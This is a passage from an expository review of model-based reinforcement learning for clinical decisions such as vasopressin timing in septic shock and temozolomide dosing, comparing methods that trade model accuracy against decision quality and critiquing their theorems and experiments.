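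Zhang and colleagues' simpler model has drawbacks. Its decision regions are groups of recorded measurements, with no hidden state, and it fills each missing value with the last one recorded. It also skips the time between decisions, so it cannot produce the hour-by-hour forecasts that POPCORN offers as a check. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2025) later developed a general algorithm on the same principle, which considers changing the behavior policy only in situations that occur often in the data.

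### Hourly steps and the timing of vasopressors

Zhang and colleagues still began by grouping the records by hour, as POPCORN does. If a nurse records low pressure at 10:10, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 10:20 and the pressure recovers by 10:50, POPCORN keeps only the last reading for that hour and drops the low one that prompted the treatment. Futoma and colleagues left better time steps to future work.

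Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied how fixed time steps can harm policies for insulin treatment. In real intensive care records, sorting events into intervals reversed the apparent order of over 70% of paired glucose readings and insulin adjustments. They then trained three algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes and tested the policies on 30 such patients. Policies trained on four-hour steps performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timings, and worse than the policy that had produced the data. Yet retrospective evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

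These figures do not apply directly to POPCORN, because the simulated trial used two-hour and four-hour steps, a different evaluation method, and algorithms that learn a policy without modelling the patient. Still, the reversal was common in the real records even with one-hour steps. Timing seems to matter for hypotension too, since Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) found in *MedGym* that it materially affected results in simulators of sepsis and acute hypotension.

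In septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, clinicians usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to learn a rule for when to add it. The study cites POPCORN for its preparation of the data in hourly steps. They derived the rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from other US hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of them would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did, and they would typically have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine.

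Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. But the result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. They calculate that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by just over 45%. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret such studies, calls the benefit larger than expected, "warranting caution", because pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs had found at most a small effect on mortality.

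A randomised trial has since tested earlier vasopressin and found that, on average, it did not improve mortality or other outcomes, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports. The trial involved 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). Earlier use was one of the main differences between the OVISS rule and ordinary practice, but the trial did not test the rule itself, which bases the start time on each patient's measurements.

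## Later methods for choosing relevant measurements and handling changed goals

POPCORN's objective is hard to optimise, and the method trains a model for a single reward, although clinicians' priorities differ between patients and change over time. Doshi-Velez's group later worked on both problems.

### Marking each measurement as signal or noise

In *On Learning Prediction-Focused Mixtures*, Sharma, Zeng and colleagues (2021) tried prediction-constrained training on mixture models, which sort patients into a few groups. They found the training slow and unstable. It required searching over learning rates as well as λ, and results varied from run to run even with the best settings.

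Their alternative builds the trade-off into the model by giving every measurement a switch. If the switch is on, the measurement counts as signal, and its distribution depends on the patient's group. If it is off, the measurement counts as noise, and one bell curve covers all patients. A single number p, chosen in advance, is the prior probability that a switch is on. Expectation-maximisation can train this model, and no step of it lowers the objective. Each round updates the probability that a measurement is signal:

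log-odds of signal = log-odds of p + average gain in log-likelihood per reading if the measurement depends on the group

A small p penalizes treating many measurements as signal, so the label has more influence on what the groups mean. In the paper's example, one measurement clusters around 0 or 6 depending on the label, while several others cluster around 0 or 6 for an unrelated reason. Four groups would describe both patterns. With only two, an ordinary mixture splits the data by the irrelevant measurements because there are more of them, but the model with switches splits it by the useful one if p is well chosen.

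The method fails when the noise falls into widely separated clusters. With a standard deviation of 1, separating clusters centered at 0 and 6 gains 0.5 ln 10 ≈ 1.15 per reading, by the formula used for the tiger problem. If the irrelevant clusters were at 0 and 60, the gain would be about 3.40, and any p low enough to switch them off would also switch off the useful measurement. Sharma and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood selects the wrong groups once the distance is large enough, and the useless signal in the tiger problem has a similar advantage.

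They also tested the method on the records of 53,236 people with HIV, predicting whether a treatment would make the virus undetectable by the next time step. The models with switches predicted this better than the same models without them. When they predicted that a treatment would fail, they picked out mutations known to cause resistance to it. But these models only predict labels and don't choose actions, so they do not replace POPCORN.

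### Choosing among models that decide equally well

Value-only training, which the later papers call decision-focused, usually has many solutions that score equally well on the training objective, like the two models of the tiger problem that produced identical beliefs. Statisticians call such models non-identifiable. This can be a problem when the goal changes, because two models that lead to the same treatment under one reward may lead to different treatments under another.

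POPCORN uses the likelihood to choose among such models. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, which they revised in 2024, instead choose the model that also does well under other rewards. Their method, robust decision-focused learning (RDF), assumes that the reward is a weighted mixture of known parts:

R_w = w R₁ + (1 − w) R₂

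In cancer treatment, R₁ might reward shrinking the tumor and R₂ might penalize side effects. Clinicians supply the current weight w̄ and a range of weights they might want later. RDF treats all weights in the range as equally likely, because experts can usually name a reasonable range but not probabilities within it. Unlike POPCORN, RDF treats the recorded measurements as the patient's full state, so there are no beliefs to update. The model only describes how each action changes that state.

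Let J_w(θ) be the value, in the real system and under weight w, of the policy that a planner computes from model θ. The objective is to

maximise the average of J_w(θ) over the range of w, subject to J_w̄(θ) ≥ δ

Sharma and colleagues write this as a minimum, but a higher J is better, so they must mean a maximum. The slip may come from an alternative version in their appendix, which minimises an error. In practice they maximise the average plus λ (J_w̄(θ) − δ), and raise or lower λ during training depending on whether the constraint holds. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this approach over the fixed λ that POPCORN uses. A very large λ gives value-only training, and when λ = 0 the current weight has no effect. The objective does not include the likelihood.

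At each training step, the program takes an evenly spaced grid of weights, computes a policy for each one and averages the gradients. POPCORN obtains its gradient by working backwards through the planner's calculations, whereas RDF uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the finished policy. Let F(π, θ) be the value that model θ forecasts for policy π. At the best policy π*, the slope ∂F/∂π is zero. When the model changes slightly, the policy must move just enough to keep the slope at zero, which gives

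dπ*/dθ = −(∂²F/∂π²)⁻¹ ∂²F/∂π∂θ

For example, if F = −(π − 2θ)², the best policy is π = 2θ. The two second derivatives are −2 and 4, so the formula correctly gives a slope of 2. Multiplying this slope by the rate at which the policy's real value changes with the policy gives the gradient for training. Finding the real value requires an accurate simulator, which Sharma and colleagues assume is available during training. For hospital records, they use the CWPDIS estimate instead.

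### An example with one parameter too few

An artificial example shows how the choice of training goal affects a model. An agent starts at (0, 0) and at each step moves either 1.5 units in the first direction or 5 units in the second, but the model has only one parameter for both step lengths. The first reward is 5 while the agent is within 2.5 units of the start in the first direction, and −1 beyond that. The second reward grows with the distance in the second direction until that distance reaches 13, where the reward drops to −201.

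Two-stage training on random actions sets the parameter to the average, (1.5 + 5)/2 = 3.25. Value-only training on the first reward sets it to about 1.5. The effect on planning follows from counting how many steps the agent can take before it crosses each limit:

| Step length | Safe steps in first direction | Safe steps in second direction |
|---|---|---|
| True values (1.5 and 5) | 1 | 2 |
| Value-only model (1.5) | 1 | 8 |
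| Two-stage model (3.25) | 0 | 4 |
| A model with 5 | 0 | 2 |

Any parameter above 1.25 and up to 2.5 gives the right count in the first direction, so the first reward does little to determine its exact value. But all of these values lead the agent over the limit in the second direction, so no single value gets both counts right. A model with a parameter of 5 rules out a safe step in the first direction, but the agent loses little because it earns the first reward without moving that way. It loses far more by overstepping the second limit.

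Sharma and colleagues trained with all the weight on the first reward, then tested with weights on it from 0.8 to 1. Across that range, RDF came close to the best return possible with one parameter, and it lost almost nothing on the original reward. The value-only model's return fell sharply as the weight moved away from 1. The two-stage model transferred better than the value-only model but not as well as RDF.

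### A bound that does not settle the comparison

Sharma and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that RDF can do better than value-only training when the reward changes. It limits the gap between the best achievable value and the value that a model forecasts. For a new weight w, the two limits are

RDF: gap ≤ ε_w / (1 − γ)

value-only training: gap ≤ γ r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and ε_w is the error in the model's one-step value calculation under weight w. They argue that RDF has the tighter bound because training reduces ε_w, while the second limit is constant.

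However, the theorem does not prove that RDF is better, because it compares RDF's measured error with the worst case for value-only training. Rewards lie between 0 and r_max, so neither a value nor a gap can exceed r_max / (1 − γ). When γ is above 0.5, the second limit is larger than this maximum and gives no information. For example, with γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, it allows a gap of 90, although no gap can exceed 10. The proof of the first limit also works for any model, so a value-only model satisfies that limit with its own ε_w.

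Sharma and colleagues found more support in a simulation of a random problem with 20 states and two actions. They trained with a weight of 0.2 and considered weights from 0 to 1. For weights above 0.8, the upper limit on RDF's gap from the optimum was below the gap they observed for the value-only model, so RDF was certainly closer to the optimum, although this was only one simulated problem.

### Tests on cancer and low blood pressure

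The first medical test used a simulator of a slow-growing brain tumor treated with the drug temozolomide. The state consists of three measures of tumor tissue, the drug concentration and the time step, and the only decision is whether to give a dose. The true dynamics follow differential equations, but Sharma and colleagues fitted a linear model. Planning with it took less than a second, while training a neural network to choose doses took hours.

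With treatment limited to between four and six doses, as for a patient who tolerates the drug badly, the RDF policies shrank the tumor by about 35% and the value-only policies by 20%. For patients who could tolerate more, both shrank it by about 50%. Several value-only models also had very different returns under new weights, which shows that non-identifiability matters in practice. Even when RDF had to match the value-only return on the original reward, it did better on average across the range.

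The second test used 5,939 stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive care database used for POPCORN. Each patient had at least seven readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg in the first 72 hours. Sharma and colleagues divided blood pressure, oxygenation and consciousness into two levels each and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, into three, which gave 24 states. The four actions were the combinations of giving or withholding vasopressors and fluids.

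They trained on 2,000 stays with a reward for good blood pressure and kidney function, then shifted the weight towards oxygenation and consciousness. RDF had the highest estimated returns across the range of weights, including for patients in a coma, whose reward gave most weight to oxygenation and consciousness. The value-only model's estimated return dropped steeply as the weight shifted. The two-stage model's estimated return varied less but was low throughout. These are off-policy estimates and have the same weaknesses as POPCORN's.

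They did not include POPCORN in this test or any of the others. They say POPCORN fails to generalise to rewards very different from the one used in training, but report no experiment to support this. In POPCORN's own test, its model transferred reasonably well to a reward based on lactate. It is therefore unclear whether training on many rewards transfers better than training on one reward and the likelihood.

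### A readable model can be false

Sharma and colleagues use a linear model partly so that people can read it. But their own results for the cancer simulator raise a serious objection. The table shows how each model predicts the drug concentration at the next step:

| | Two-stage | Value-only | RDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of current concentration | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Effect of giving a dose | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
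| Effect of the time step | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Typical prediction error | 0.14 | 3.94 | 1.70 |

The two-stage model describes the drug well. In it, 76% of the concentration carries over to the next step, a dose adds 0.76, and time has no effect of its own. In the RDF model, the drug builds up as treatment goes on. Taken literally, the model's coefficient for time incorrectly implies that the same patient with the same dose would have a concentration 1.3 higher ten steps later, nearly twice the effect of a dose. The RDF model's typical error is 12 times that of the two-stage model.

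The false effect is still useful for planning. Because the model overestimates the concentration late in treatment, its policy holds back doses when the reward penalises side effects. The value-only model makes the opposite error and doses more aggressively. Sharma and colleagues accept that the relationship is "not accurate" but point out that it leads to good policies across the range of weights. They say that a restricted model always involves a trade-off, and that the two-stage model is accurate but produces a poor policy.

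That defence is weaker here because a linear model can describe the drug almost exactly, so training for decisions introduced an error that the model's limits did not require. This probably happened because the linear model describes the tumor badly and the false drug effect compensates for this.

Sharma and colleagues also reply that an inspectable model lets clinicians spot nonsensical associations, for example those that arise because the records lack an important feature. A clinician could notice that the time effect is implausible, but it would be hard to know what to do next, because setting the coefficient to zero would make the model more truthful but might make its policy worse. The hypotension model has the same problem. In the records, the next blood pressure depends partly on the patient's earlier condition, which the model leaves out, and RDF learned some transitions opposite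 to the average in the data. Sharma and colleagues present this as a useful adjustment, but a clinician reading the table would see the wrong effect of treatment.

### Whether more goals make a model truer

On all four quantities that they report for the cancer simulator, the RDF model's predictions are more accurate than the value-only model's. A theory of value equivalence helps explain why training on more goals might have this effect. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a planner's basic calculation, the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, it is

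(T_π v)(s) = expected value of [reward + γ v(next state)]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same result for every combination. Grimm and colleagues point out that "we are free to use other criteria to choose between them", which is what POPCORN does with likelihood and RDF with other rewards. They also prove that as the sets grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the real system, until only the true model is left. With S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of dimensions in which the transition probabilities can still vary is at most

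S (S A − m k)

For a table of the size used for hypotension, with S = 24 and A = 4, the limit starts at 2,304. If the policies cover all four actions, each new independent function lowers the limit by 96, so 24 functions are needed to determine the table completely.

A fine grid of reward weights adds far fewer constraints than it might seem to. For a fixed policy, the value under a mixed reward is the same mixture of its values under R₁ and R₂, and Grimm and colleagues prove that such mixtures add no constraint. A new weight adds information only if it changes the policy. RDF also requires less than value equivalence does, because the resulting policies only need to be good. The result that only the true model remains assumes that the true model is among the candidates. If all the candidates are too simple, adding policies and functions eventually leaves no equivalent model.

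*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up paper, describes such models as able to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Leaving out something irrelevant is harmless to a reader who knows it is missing. The cancer model, however, includes the drug concentration and describes it incorrectly.

### Keeping accuracy in the training goal

Recent work has returned to combining accuracy and decisions in one objective, as POPCORN does. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, study digital twins, which are virtual models that let people simulate different plans for a real system. Users may want to inspect the simulations, so accuracy matters alongside the ranking of the plans. The training loss is

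(1 − λ) × (simulation error) + λ × (ranking error)

The ranking error compares the order in which the twin places a set of candidate policies with the order given by an off-policy estimate.

Amad and van der Schaar prove that if no available model matches the real system, the best-fitting one will rank some pair of policies wrongly under some reward. Suppose a treatment works 60% of the time but the model predicts 50%. If success earns a reward of 1 and an alternative guarantees 0.55, the model ranks the alternative higher although the treatment is better. The argument applies to every imperfect model, including one trained for decisions, so no small model ranks policies correctly under all possible rewards.

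One of their examples also shows that a model that fits well overall can be wrong about the actions being compared. An action a changes the state by a − a³ plus noise, and the model has to be a straight line. Over actions from −1.5 to 1.5, the best-fitting line has a slope of about −0.35, so it predicts that a larger action lowers the state. But the candidate policies use actions of −0.58, 0 and 0.58, and in that range a larger action raises the state. Training on rankings gives the line a positive slope, which is closer to the truth for those policies, though it fits less well over the full range.

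In six simulated control tasks, their method reduced average regret, the value lost by not picking the best policy, by 54%, while its prediction error rose by 17%. In a cancer simulator, regret for choosing among five treatment plans fell from 59.56 to 26.96, and the error rose by only 2%. The method also roughly halved regret on 11 policies not used in training. These models are flexible neural networks, which may explain why decisions improved with so little loss of accuracy. Users can't interpret them coefficient by coefficient, as they could a linear model, and have to judge them by their simulations. The method also inherits any errors in the off-policy estimates, and the tests with new policies did not change the reward.

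*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) addresses the amount of computation needed for training and a way the training loss can favor false parameters. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Finding the best policy then becomes a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Computing the gradient requires inverting a matrix with one row per state, whereas an earlier method needed one row per state-action pair. For a problem the size of the hypotension model, this reduces the matrix from 96 rows to 24.

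But the occupancy measure computed from a model may be impossible in the real system. A model could predict that patients spend most of their time in a healthy state, and that model would do well under a loss that only adds up the rewards for those visits. Zhao and colleagues add terms that penalize visits inconsistent with the real dynamics, and prove that the true parameters then minimize the loss. RDF avoids this bias by evaluating each policy in the real system or a simulator of it.

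The guarantee allows solutions other than the true parameters. Any model with an optimal and realistic occupancy measure does equally well, and since that measure is zero for actions the policy never takes, the model can be wrong about the effects of those actions. A clinician who used it to predict the outcome of a different treatment could get a false answer. Training also requires the true dynamics of each example, which hospital records do not include.

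In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their best version had an average regret of about 3, compared with 10 for the earlier decision-focused method and 45 for two-stage training. On a larger inventory problem, it trained about 40 times faster than the earlier method. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on medical data.
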